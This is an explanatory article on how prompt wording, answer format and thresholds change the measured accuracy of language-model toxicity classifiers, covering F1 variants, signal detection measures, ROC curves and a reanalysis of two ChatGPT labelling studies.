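# How Prompt Wording Changes the Measured Accuracy of Language-Model Content Classifiers, and How to Report It

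## Classifying content by asking a language model

Content classification means sorting texts into categories, such as toxic and non-toxic. Online platforms use it to find comments for moderators to review, and social scientists use it to measure how much abuse a forum contains. For most of the past decade, engineers usually trained a dedicated classifier on human-labelled examples. A newer method is to describe the category in plain words to a large language model, a general-purpose system that generates text, and ask whether a comment fits the description. This needs no training data, and anyone who can write a question can set it up in minutes. But two researchers who word the question differently can get different labels from the same model on the same comments, and so report different accuracy for the model.

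### From a prompt to a label

The researcher writes an instruction that names the category, usually defines it, and lists the permitted answers. A program pastes each text into the instruction and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model generates an answer, and a few lines of code turn that answer into a label, a step known as parsing.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) labelled more than a million news comments with Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Their main prompt offers four lettered options (very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic), defines the first two in a line each, and requests a single letter. The program cuts any comment longer than 2,000 characters and allows the model at most five tokens, or word pieces, of output. The parser takes the first capital option letter that stands alone and labels the comment toxic if that letter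 is A or B. The researchers chose to count "hard to say" as not toxic.

Sometimes the model doesn't give a letter, for instance because it starts to explain its answer and hits the token limit. Yue and Vance counted such answers from Haiku as not toxic, which affected only 0.012% of comments. For Sonnet 5.5, another Claude model, they dropped the whole discussion thread instead. In one run on Reddit posts, 4.6% of answers were unusable, mostly for entries with no text, and at that rate the parsing rule can begin to affect the results.

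Researchers can also classify content without using the model's written answer. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. With models whose internals are open, Yue and Vance took the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to one, and summed those of the two toxic options. This gives a score between 0 and 1 without asking the model for a number.

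### Perspective and its closure

The best-known trained classifier for this work is Perspective API, an online service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A user sends it a comment, without writing a question about it, and gets back a score, such as the 0.9 out of 1.0 in the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the same definition applies to every user. Perspective API also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

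The classifier learns its definition of toxicity from human labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe training on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity. The network's final layer outputs one number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the text is toxic. The user chooses only an attribute and a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, used 0.20, the value that worked best on their validation data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite 0.7 as an example of the ad hoc thresholds they found in the literature, and add that many papers report no threshold.

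Perspective's definition of toxicity stayed fixed, but the model changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) criticizes Jigsaw for retraining the model without announcing every update and for not letting users call an earlier version. Still, a reader who saw "measured with Perspective" in a paper knew at least roughly what counted as toxic.

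Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, so much research needs a replacement. Yue and Vance expect language models to make the next measurements.

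This seems likely. Some of the candidates are guard models, language models built to judge content against a policy in the prompt. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, these shift the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, so many new people will be making it, and researchers version their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw versioned its model. Writing more into the prompt may not solve the problem either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate reclaimed slurs, found that adding definitions improved some judgments and worsened others.

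### Gold labels

Researchers measure how good a classifier is by comparing its answers with gold labels, which come from people. Yue and Vance took their news comments from Civil Comments, an archive in which several crowd workers rated each comment. The gold label for a comment is toxic when at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. About two thirds of the comments have exactly four raters, and for these, a two-two split counts as toxic.

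Raters disagree a lot. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Atil and colleagues gave six students three rounds of training, and the students' alpha for toxicity was 0.56. The three earlier datasets the paper lists for comparison had alphas of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64.

Raters disagree more on the texts that a classifier is supposed to find. In a pilot of 200 comments for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant speech on TikTok, raters were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority called acceptable but only 30% of those it called anti-immigrant. Taking a majority vote offsets some of this disagreement. A domain expert who relabelled 120 comments from the same study without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3%.

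A gold label combines coders' opinions according to some convention, and the choice of convention affects the classifier's score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same model outputs with individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. The outputs generally agreed more with the majority vote.

The instructions given to raters also matter. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions behind the training labels required only one of the two. A researcher who copies the public definition into a prompt and scores the model against such labels is unintentionally using two slightly different definitions of toxicity.

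### Precision, recall and F1

Imagine 1,000 comments, of which the gold labels call 80 toxic. A model flags 120 comments as toxic. (These counts are invented.)

| | Gold label: toxic | Gold label: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that are toxic under the gold labels, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that the gold labels also call toxic: 60 out of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags: 60 out of 80, or 0.75. The usual F-score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

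F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. A model that flagged all 1,000 comments would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.08 and its F1 only 0.15. Plain accuracy can be high even for a model that never flags anything. Such a model would label 920 of the 1,000 comments correctly, the same number as the model in the table.

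This F1 is for the toxic class alone. Some papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the toxic and non-toxic classes. In the table, the non-toxic F1 is 0.96, so macro F1 is 0.78, which makes the same model look much better.

F1 also changes with prevalence. If the model still finds 75% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 6.5% of the others, but half the dataset is toxic, precision rises to 0.92 and F1 to 0.83. Prevalence in real datasets differs by about this much. In Yue and Vance's main corpus, 7.6% of the news comments are toxic, compared with 47% of the test set that Atil and colleagues built. F-scores from two such datasets therefore can't be used to rank two models.

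An F1 of 1.0 is not a realistic ceiling either. Yue and Vance compared one randomly chosen rater per news comment with the majority of the other raters. The chosen raters found 59.5% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the rest, which gives an F1 a little under 0.5.

### Three ways to change a prompt

Prompt variants are different versions of an instruction for the same classification task. Grouping them all as "wording" hides that a change in the labels can be a fault in one case and correct in another.

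Two prompts can have different wording but the same meaning. One of Yue and Vance's prompts requests the answer "with a single letter", another "with one letter". A sensible person would judge a comment the same way under both prompts, and a model should too. Some labels change even when the same model gets the same prompt again (2.4% of Haiku's flags did in one such repeat). If rewording changes more labels than this rerun variation accounts for, the model is unstable. But it is hard to know whether two wordings really mean the same thing. "Likely to make you leave a discussion" and "likely to make people leave a discussion" look interchangeable, yet a thick-skinned reader could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

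**Changing the form of the answer.** A binary question has two possible answers, such as toxic and not toxic. A graded question asks for a number or one of several ordered categories. When a prompt changes from one form to the other, it is less clear what should happen to the labels. Ideally, a model would rank nastier comments above milder ones under both forms, but a rating of 40 becomes a label only after somebody picks a threshold, and the number of flagged comments depends on that threshold.

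Graded scales can also introduce a new definition unnoticed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses a seven-point toxicity scale that describes point 3 partly as mild stereotyping and point 6 as explicit discrimination or a severe verbal attack. Point 7 covers hate speech and also text that many people would probably find offensive, so it depends partly on readers' reactions, while the lower points describe the language itself. A study that replaced a yes/no question about rudeness with this scale would change both the answer format and the definition of what it was measuring.

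Changing the definition in a prompt can change the correct answer. Hate speech is an attack on people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Calling another commenter an idiot is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but is not hate speech, so a model that answers yes to a toxicity question and no to a hate-speech question is correct both times. On one set of Reddit conversations, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments under Yue and Vance's toxicity question and 14.8% under their hate-speech question. The toxicity question had four options and the hate-speech question had two, so the definition may not account for the whole gap.

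If the gold labels record hate speech and the prompt asks about toxicity, every ordinary insult that the model correctly calls toxic counts as a false positive. Precision falls, and F1 usually falls with it, because the two definitions differ. The same mismatch can occur when the labels and the prompt both use the word "toxicity", since its definition varies. Atil and colleagues include sexual harassment, and they note that some earlier work treats any text with a swear word as toxic, even a compliment.

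### One comment, two questions

One comment in Civil Comments reads, in full, "You're lecturing a fence post." None of its raters called it toxic. Yue and Vance give two prompts that could be used to classify it, both with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The binary prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether the comment is toxic. The graded prompt requires a number from 0 (not toxic at all) to 100 (extremely toxic).

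Suppose a model answers yes to the binary question and 35 to the graded one. The answers are consistent because the remark is a bit rude, and 35 is a reasonable rating for that. But a researcher who counts ratings of 50 or more as toxic would get a toxic label from the binary prompt and a non-toxic label from the graded one. With a threshold of 30, the labels would agree. Neither prompt states how rude a remark must be to count as toxic. The researcher sets that cutoff for the graded question by choosing a threshold, but leaves it to the model for the binary question.

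Against the gold label, the yes is a false positive and the 35 is correct. If the model gave the same two answers for a different comment, which all four raters found mildly rude and therefore marked as toxic, the yes would be correct and the 35 would be a false negative. The votes record how many raters called a comment toxic, and *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) observes that, for labels of this kind, that may differ from how intense the toxicity is.

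## How a reworded question changes an F-score

Rewording a yes/no question about toxicity can move the model's cutoff for calling a comment toxic. It can also change how well the model tells toxic comments from harmless ones, which is what most readers think an F-score measures. Both changes affect F1, so readers can't tell from F1 alone which one occurred.

### Two prompts with the same discrimination

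Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of human judgment, separates the two effects. In its simplest version, a classifier gives every comment an internal toxicity score. The scores of non-toxic comments form a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of toxic comments form a bell curve of the same width further to the right. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination, which is how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above the others. The classifier labels a comment toxic if its score is above a threshold.

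Suppose that d′ is 2.4 and that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. Under prompt A the model behaves as if its threshold were 1.12, and under prompt B as if it were 2.15. The rest follows from the bell curves:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Other comments flagged, of 900 | about 118 | about 14 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
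| F1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The two bell curves are equally far apart under both prompts, so prompt B does not make the model better at recognizing toxicity, although someone who saw only the last row would probably conclude that it does. The prompts differ in their operating point, the pair of true-positive rate (another name for recall) and false-positive rate at which the classifier works. These rates are 0.90 and 0.13 under prompt A, and 0.60 and 0.016 under prompt B.

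If 300 of the 1,000 comments are toxic instead, and both prompts keep the same operating points, prompt A catches 270 of them and wrongly flags about 92 other comments, for an F1 of 0.82. Prompt B catches 180 and wrongly flags about 11, for an F1 of 0.73. Prompt A now scores higher, although neither the model nor the prompts have changed. The two prompts have the same F1 when about 18% of comments are toxic. The toxic share is below 18% in Yue and Vance's news comments and far above it in the test set of Atil and colleagues, so two careful teams using these datasets could recommend opposite prompts for the same model.

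Researchers can also run the calculation backwards, from the two rates to d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.90) is 1.28. The second quantity, the criterion c, measures the classifier's bias toward answering no. Both prompts have a d′ of 2.4, but c is −0.08 for prompt A and 0.95 for prompt B. For comparison, the individual human raters whom Yue and Vance scored against the other raters have a d′ of about 1.75.

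### How far real prompts move the threshold

The example is hypothetical, but Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the effect of prompts in a related task, refusing unsafe requests. They counted a refusal as a "yes" and gave 13 models many different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. After they accounted for the other factors, the choice of model explained 91% of the variation in d′ and the type of prompt explained 8%. The type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more readily, but did not reliably improve d′.

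The average d′ in that study was close to 2.4, so the worked example uses a realistic d′. But its criterion shift between prompts A and B is larger than the study's average. In the study, the criterion averaged 0.30 under the refusing prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts, and that difference of 0.25 is a quarter of the shift in the example. With 100 toxic comments in 1,000, it would raise F1 only from about 0.68 to 0.71.

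Some small edits have a much larger effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had open-weight models classify German texts as human- or AI-written. Swapping the order of the two answers in the prompt moved the criterion by 0.78 on average. One model, OLMo 2, labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together.

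The same swap changed d′ by 0.16 on average, in no consistent direction. That would be a small change for a classifier with a d′ of 2.4, but many of Laubrock's models had a d′ near zero. So we can't attribute every prompt effect to the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also changed both discrimination and the criterion.

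In content moderation, the same addition to the input can affect two models differently. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, which take plain-language instructions but return a probability or a choice instead of text. When they added similar past cases and the decisions on them to the input, Jev generally became better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones, while Laya often just flagged a different share of posts. Mazzoni and Failla could distinguish these effects because they reported both F1 and a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

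### ROC curves, average precision and matched flag rates

When a classifier returns scores, a researcher can lower the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each step. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the worked example, prompts A and B are two points on one curve. A better classifier's curve passes closer to the top left corner, where a classifier would catch every toxic comment and flag nothing else.

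The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking no better than chance gives 0.5. Under the equal-variance model, AUROC is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below d′/√2, which is 0.955 for both prompts. Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC, because each of the two rates comes from only one gold class.

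This can also make AUROC look too good when toxicity is rare. Prompt A's false-positive rate is only 13%, but 57% of its flags are wrong. Average precision is closer to what a moderator would notice. It is the average of the precision values measured at each toxic comment, going down the list from the highest score. In the example it is about 0.79 with 100 toxic comments and 0.91 with 300, so, like F1, it is not comparable across datasets with different prevalence. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) rescales a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, so that a random ranking scores 0 instead of roughly the prevalence, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

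A third option is to compare prompts at a matched flag rate. Prompt A flags 208 comments and prompt B flags 74, so part of any difference between them is just volume. Instead, take the 74 highest-scoring comments under each prompt. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (toxic comments flagged) / (all comments flagged + all toxic comments)

and matching the flag rate fixes the whole denominator. Whichever prompt catches more toxic comments then has the higher precision, recall and F1. In the example both catch 60, and both get 0.69. This comparison suits a team that can review a fixed number of comments per day, though it covers only one point on the curve. Two prompts that tie at 74 flags could still differ at 208.

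AUROC and d′ also miss some differences between prompts. Two prompts with the same AUROC can rank individual comments differently, and their ROC curves can cross, so that one is better at low flag rates and the other at high ones. The equal-variance model assumes that the curves don't cross, which is a reason not to rely on a d′ computed from a single operating point when scores are available. If someone is going to use prompt A as it stands, with yes/no answers and no way to adjust them, the F1 at its operating point is a fair description of the performance they will get on data with the same prevalence, but it does not isolate the model's ability to distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

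### The threshold that gives the best F1

The best F1 available in the example is about 0.71, at a threshold that flags roughly 97 comments, 70 of them toxic. Neither prompt reaches it. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that when scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of the comments with a score of 0.3 are toxic.

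The formula above shows why. Flagging one more comment adds 1 to the denominator. If the comment has probability s of being toxic, it also adds 2s to the numerator on average. The fraction rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1, so s must be larger than half the current F1. The best policy is therefore to flag comments in order, starting with the one most likely to be toxic, and stop when the next comment's probability is below half the current F1.

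In the example, the best threshold is therefore a probability of about 36%. Prompt A behaves as if it flagged every comment with at least an 8% chance of being toxic, and prompt B as if it required 52%. Prompt B scores higher only because its threshold is closer to the best one. With 300 toxic comments, the best F1 rises to 0.83 and the best threshold to about 41%, so to maximize F1, a comment with a 38% chance of being toxic should be flagged in the first dataset but not in the second.

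Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes it can never exceed 0.5. A prompt that makes a model flag only comments that are more likely toxic than not will usually flag too few to maximize F1, even though this produces the fewest errors overall. By the same rule, an uninformative classifier that gives every comment the same probability gets its best F1 by flagging everything. With 10% toxic comments, it would score 0.18, against 0 for flagging nothing. Lipton and colleagues consider this undesirable.

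Calibration matters for finding the best threshold, but it doesn't change the highest F1 a score can reach. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks texts in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 with the right threshold. If prompts A and B produced scores, a researcher could tune a threshold for each on comments outside the test set, and both would reach an F1 of about 0.71.

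Tuning the thresholds can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) compares several classifiers on an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset. The best F1 was 58.0% before tuning and 67.5% afterwards, the highest value possible on that data. In a test of hate-speech detectors, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that some had almost the same F1 over a wide range of thresholds, while the F1 of others dropped sharply outside a narrow one. A prompt that shifted the operating point by the same amount in two models could therefore barely affect one model's F1 but greatly lower the other's.

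### What a yes or no hides

A yes/no prompt yields one operating point and no curve, because the researcher can neither see the model's threshold nor move it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using rescaled token probabilities, as Yue and Vance did for their lettered options. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the rescaled score for "yes" is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. A program that picks the more likely answer applies a threshold of 0.5 to this score. With the score, the researcher can choose any other threshold and compute AUROC.

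Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When the question was whether an X-ray was normal, its answer was no every time, so its F1 for normal X-rays would be zero. Yet the rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.921. With a threshold of 0.005, which Wienholt and colleagues picked on separate images, the model correctly classified 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the others. When the question was about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model answered yes too often at the default threshold. It correctly classified 99.4% of the X-rays with a device but only 10.8% of those without one. From the yes/no answers alone, a reader would have thought the model useless at both tasks.

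Some classifiers with a low F1 also rank texts poorly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) scored hate-speech judgments at a threshold of 0.5, where the small model Qwen3-4B found only 24% of the hateful texts about Muslims and 52% of those about LGBTQ+ people. The study attributes this to the model defaulting to "not hate". A lower threshold could correct that if the ranking were good, but AUROC across all the study's models and target groups ran only from 0.48 to 0.77, and at 0.48 no threshold helps. Laubrock's models did even worse. In 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and the underlying probabilities of "AI" were often higher for human texts than for AI texts. A reluctance to say "AI" would lower all these probabilities alike, so it can't explain the reversed order.

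There are also practical limits on what token probabilities can recover:

- Many providers don't share them. Of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested, seven did not.
- They bunch up at the extremes. For the other two models, between 65% and 94% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99, where small rounding differences decide the order. *MoVa* (2025), a study of moral values in text, reads probabilities only for the 20 likeliest tokens. If the opposite label is not among them, it sets the score of the chosen label to 1.0, so all such texts are tied.
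- They include a taste for particular words or letters. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) swapped the meanings of the answers A and B, and the probability of the same underlying answer changed so much that the study assigned the letters at random from then on.

If a model favors one answer letter equally for all comments, only the threshold shifts. Assigning the letters at random evens out the preference on average, but it raises some comments in the ranking and lowers others. To measure discrimination, it would be safer to ask about each comment under both letter assignments and average the two scores. The same applies to the words "yes" and "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether they should take an action, and 18 of 21 answered yes less often than the rule they were given called for. To check whether the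 word itself was the cause, the study also asked reversed questions, in which "no" meant that the model should act.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number avoids the need for token probabilities, but the numbers are coarse. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the stated confidences allowed between 1 and 13 distinct thresholds, with a median of six. Asking for three decimal places worsened the ranking in all six cases they tried. The usual recalibration methods don't help either, because they rescale the scores without changing their order.

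### Which F1 a paper reports

F1 for the toxic class and macro F1 can already give different impressions of the same classifier. A third version, weighted F1, averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. When 90% of comments are non-toxic, the non-toxic F1 makes up 90% of the result. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) places weighted F1 next to plain accuracy in how it behaves, and questions why anyone would prefer it to accuracy. Here are the two prompts again, with 100 toxic comments in 1,000, beside a classifier that flags nothing:

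| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-class F1 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The gap between the prompts is half as large in weighted F1 as in toxic-class F1. A classifier that labels nothing as toxic scores only 0.04 lower than prompt A in weighted F1 and has higher accuracy.

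Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. As *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out, some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then compute one F1 from those averages. The second formula can give a much too high score to a classifier that is heavily biased towards one class, and the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. For prompt A, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.79. For prompt B, both give 0.83, so the second formula would shrink the difference between the prompts by more than a third.

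In *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (August 2026), Shen, Su and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier and tested it on data with about one toxic comment for every 25 others. At a single threshold, the same set of labels scored 0.96 in weighted F1, 0.77 in macro F1 and 0.57 in toxic-class F1. Judging by weighted F1 alone, the problem would seem nearly solved, but the toxic-class F1 suggests that the classifier makes a lot of mistakes on the comments it is meant to find.

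Shen and colleagues also gave a language model several variants of a toxicity prompt, and weighted F1 ranged only from 0.911 to 0.918. Across variants of a prompt for labelling emotions, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The small range for toxicity is weak evidence that wording hardly matters there, because weighted F1 can be high even when a classifier finds no toxic texts. In the paper's main test of the language model, only 20 of 520 texts were toxic, and flagging nothing would have scored 0.943, slightly more than the model's 0.940.

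Shen and colleagues don't state which texts they used for the prompt variants. If they were the same 520, the narrow range could hide large differences in how well the prompts detect toxic texts. For example, one prompt might catch all 20 toxic texts and wrongly flag 60 others, while another catches only 5 and wrongly flags 38. Their toxic-class F1 scores would be 0.40 and 0.16, but both weighted F1 scores would be 0.9155. The real variants may well have been as similar as they look, but confirming that would require toxic-class F1 or the four counts behind it.

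## Experiments comparing a yes/no question with a numerical score

Two studies tested whether a yes/no question or a numerical score gives better toxicity labels. They used the same collection of about 3,480 social media comments, but their results seem to disagree. Both tested models that are now years out of date, so their F-scores are a poor guide to current models' performance. The comparison is still useful because the papers contain enough numbers to identify the probable source of the disagreement.

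### Two yes/no questions with the same definition

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, whether comments about political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. The gold label for each comment was the majority vote of five crowd workers. Of the 3,481 comments, 803 (23%) were labelled toxic. The share is high because the dataset's creators used a trained classifier to pick comments likely to be harmful.

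The first two of the five prompts were yes/no questions, and for toxicity both used Jigsaw's definition. The first repeated the question the crowd workers had answered, "Do you think this comment is toxic?", with the options yes and no. The second described a data annotation task and told the model to reply with only yes or no. Most people would treat these as the same question. The flag rates and d′ in the table were calculated from the published precision, recall and class counts.

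| | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, first wording | 59% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Toxic, second wording | 42% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Offensive, first wording | 43% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Offensive, second wording | 20% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Hateful, first wording | 30% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| Hateful, second wording | 9% | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 1.2 |

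ChatGPT answered yes much less often under the second wording for every concept. This raised F1 for toxicity, where ChatGPT had flagged far too many comments under the first wording, and lowered it for offensiveness. For hatefulness, ChatGPT flagged about 980 comments under the first wording and about 305 under the second, and recall fell by more than half, but the two F1 scores are only 0.04 apart. Someone who saw only those scores might think the wordings were interchangeable.

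The second wording has a slightly lower d′ in all three cases, including toxicity, where its F1 is higher. The toxicity F1 therefore rose because ChatGPT moved to an operating point that suited these gold labels better, not because it got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Rerun variation can't explain the change, because when Li and colleagues repeated the second prompt, the toxicity labels agreed across runs with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98.

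The fourth prompt, also a yes/no question, added to the second wording a request for an explanation on the line after the answer. ChatGPT then labeled 666 comments hateful, more than twice as many as before. The yes or no still came first, so writing the explanation can't have changed it, and the request alone seems to have caused the increase.

### A score with a tuned threshold

The third prompt kept the definition and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the comment was toxic. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for turning the scores into labels. They chose 0.9 for toxicity, because the F1 of both classes kept rising up to that threshold, and 0.7 for hateful and offensive comments. With these thresholds, the score did better than the yes/no questions on hateful comments and on toxicity, where the gain was clearest in the F1 of the non-toxic class.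 It made no noticeable difference for offensive comments.

They picked the thresholds on the same comments they used to evaluate the prompts. This favors the score, though probably not by much, since they had only five thresholds to choose from and thousands of comments. It matters more that the yes/no questions had no threshold to tune, so the comparison was between a score at the best of five thresholds and a yes/no question at whatever threshold ChatGPT applied.

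The paper's appendix makes it possible to estimate what would have happened at 0.5. One table there sorts the toxicity scores into bands and gives the precision and recall for each band, which is enough to recover roughly how many comments fell into it. (The caption credits the scores to the second prompt, but that prompt returned only yes or no, so this must be a slip.)

| Threshold | Comments flagged as toxic | Flag rate |
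|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,900 | 55% |
| 0.7 | about 1,800 | 51% |
| 0.9 | about 930 | 27% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the score would have produced 1,900 flags. Only about 800 comments are toxic, so its F1 couldn't have exceeded about 0.59 even if it had flagged all of them. The second yes/no question got 0.61, so the score's advantage on toxicity depends on the higher threshold.

The table also shows that ChatGPT used the scale unevenly. Only about 370 comments scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes little. Moving it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes about half the flags. Li and colleagues doubted whether a comment scored 0.6 was more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.4.

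### Sixteen prompts and three models

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by three of the same four researchers and two new colleagues. They wrote 16 prompts for toxicity by combining four choices: a yes/no label or a score from 0 to 1, a definition or none, an explanation or none, and a standard or a concise version. They used a crossed design, testing all 16 prompts on the same texts with ChatGPT, Google's PaLM2 and Falcon-7B, a small open model.

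Each row below covers eight of the 16 prompts and gives macro F1.

| | PaLM2 | ChatGPT | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Score from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Definition | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| No definition | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Explanation | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Standard length | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Concise | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

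For PaLM2 and ChatGPT, yes/no labels were more accurate than scores, the reverse of the earlier result for toxicity. But the answer format wasn't clearly more important than the other choices. For PaLM2, shortening the prompt reduced accuracy as much as switching to a score did. Atreja and colleagues analyzed one choice at a time, and they acknowledge that the choices may interact. For example, a definition might raise accuracy with labels and lower it with scores, and these averages wouldn't show it.

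The prompts also differ in ways that aren't clear from the row names. The standard prompts with a definition add that the model should call a text toxic "only if it satisfies the definition", which could make it answer yes less often regardless of the definition. The standard prompts that request an explanation also tell the model to respond with only a yes or a no, or only a number, so the two instructions conflict. GPT-3 wrote the concise versions, and the researchers checked that no information was missing. However, one concise version asks for the text's "toxicity level" where the standard version asks for the probability that the text is toxic, and a mildly rude comment could have a low toxicity level but a high probability of being toxic.

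Falcon-7B is the exception to the pattern because it did better with scores, but its result is not good evidence for using them. In this study's gold labels, 595 of the 3,480 comments are toxic. A classifier that always answered yes would get a macro F1 of 0.15, and Falcon-7B got 0.16 with yes/no labels. Across all the prompts, it called 78% of comments toxic when it didn't have to explain its answer and 92% when it did. Asking for a score raised its macro F1 to 0.37, still below the 0.45 of a classifier that always answers no. The improvement probably came only from the model no longer calling nearly every comment toxic.

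Always answering no is also 83% accurate on these labels, slightly better than PaLM2's average of 82%. PaLM2's macro F1 is much higher, at 0.73 against 0.45 for always answering no. The paper mostly uses accuracy to discuss its prompts, but on a dataset like this one, a prompt can score higher on accuracy simply by making the model flag less.

The effects on other tasks were sometimes larger. When ChatGPT had to explain its answers, the share of film-review texts that it called neutral rose from about 19% to 54%. Adding definitions raised its macro F1 from 0.47 to 0.62 on a task that sorted news coverage of guns into nine categories. These results are a reason not to reuse the best toxicity prompt for another task.

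### Why the two studies disagree

The threshold is the most likely explanation for the different results. Li and colleagues tuned theirs and chose 0.9. Atreja and colleagues don't state how they turned a toxicity score into a yes or no. A natural choice would be 0.5. By the estimate above, Li and colleagues' score would also have done worse than their second yes/no question at that threshold. The two results for ChatGPT would then be compatible, because the score did worse without tuning and better with it.

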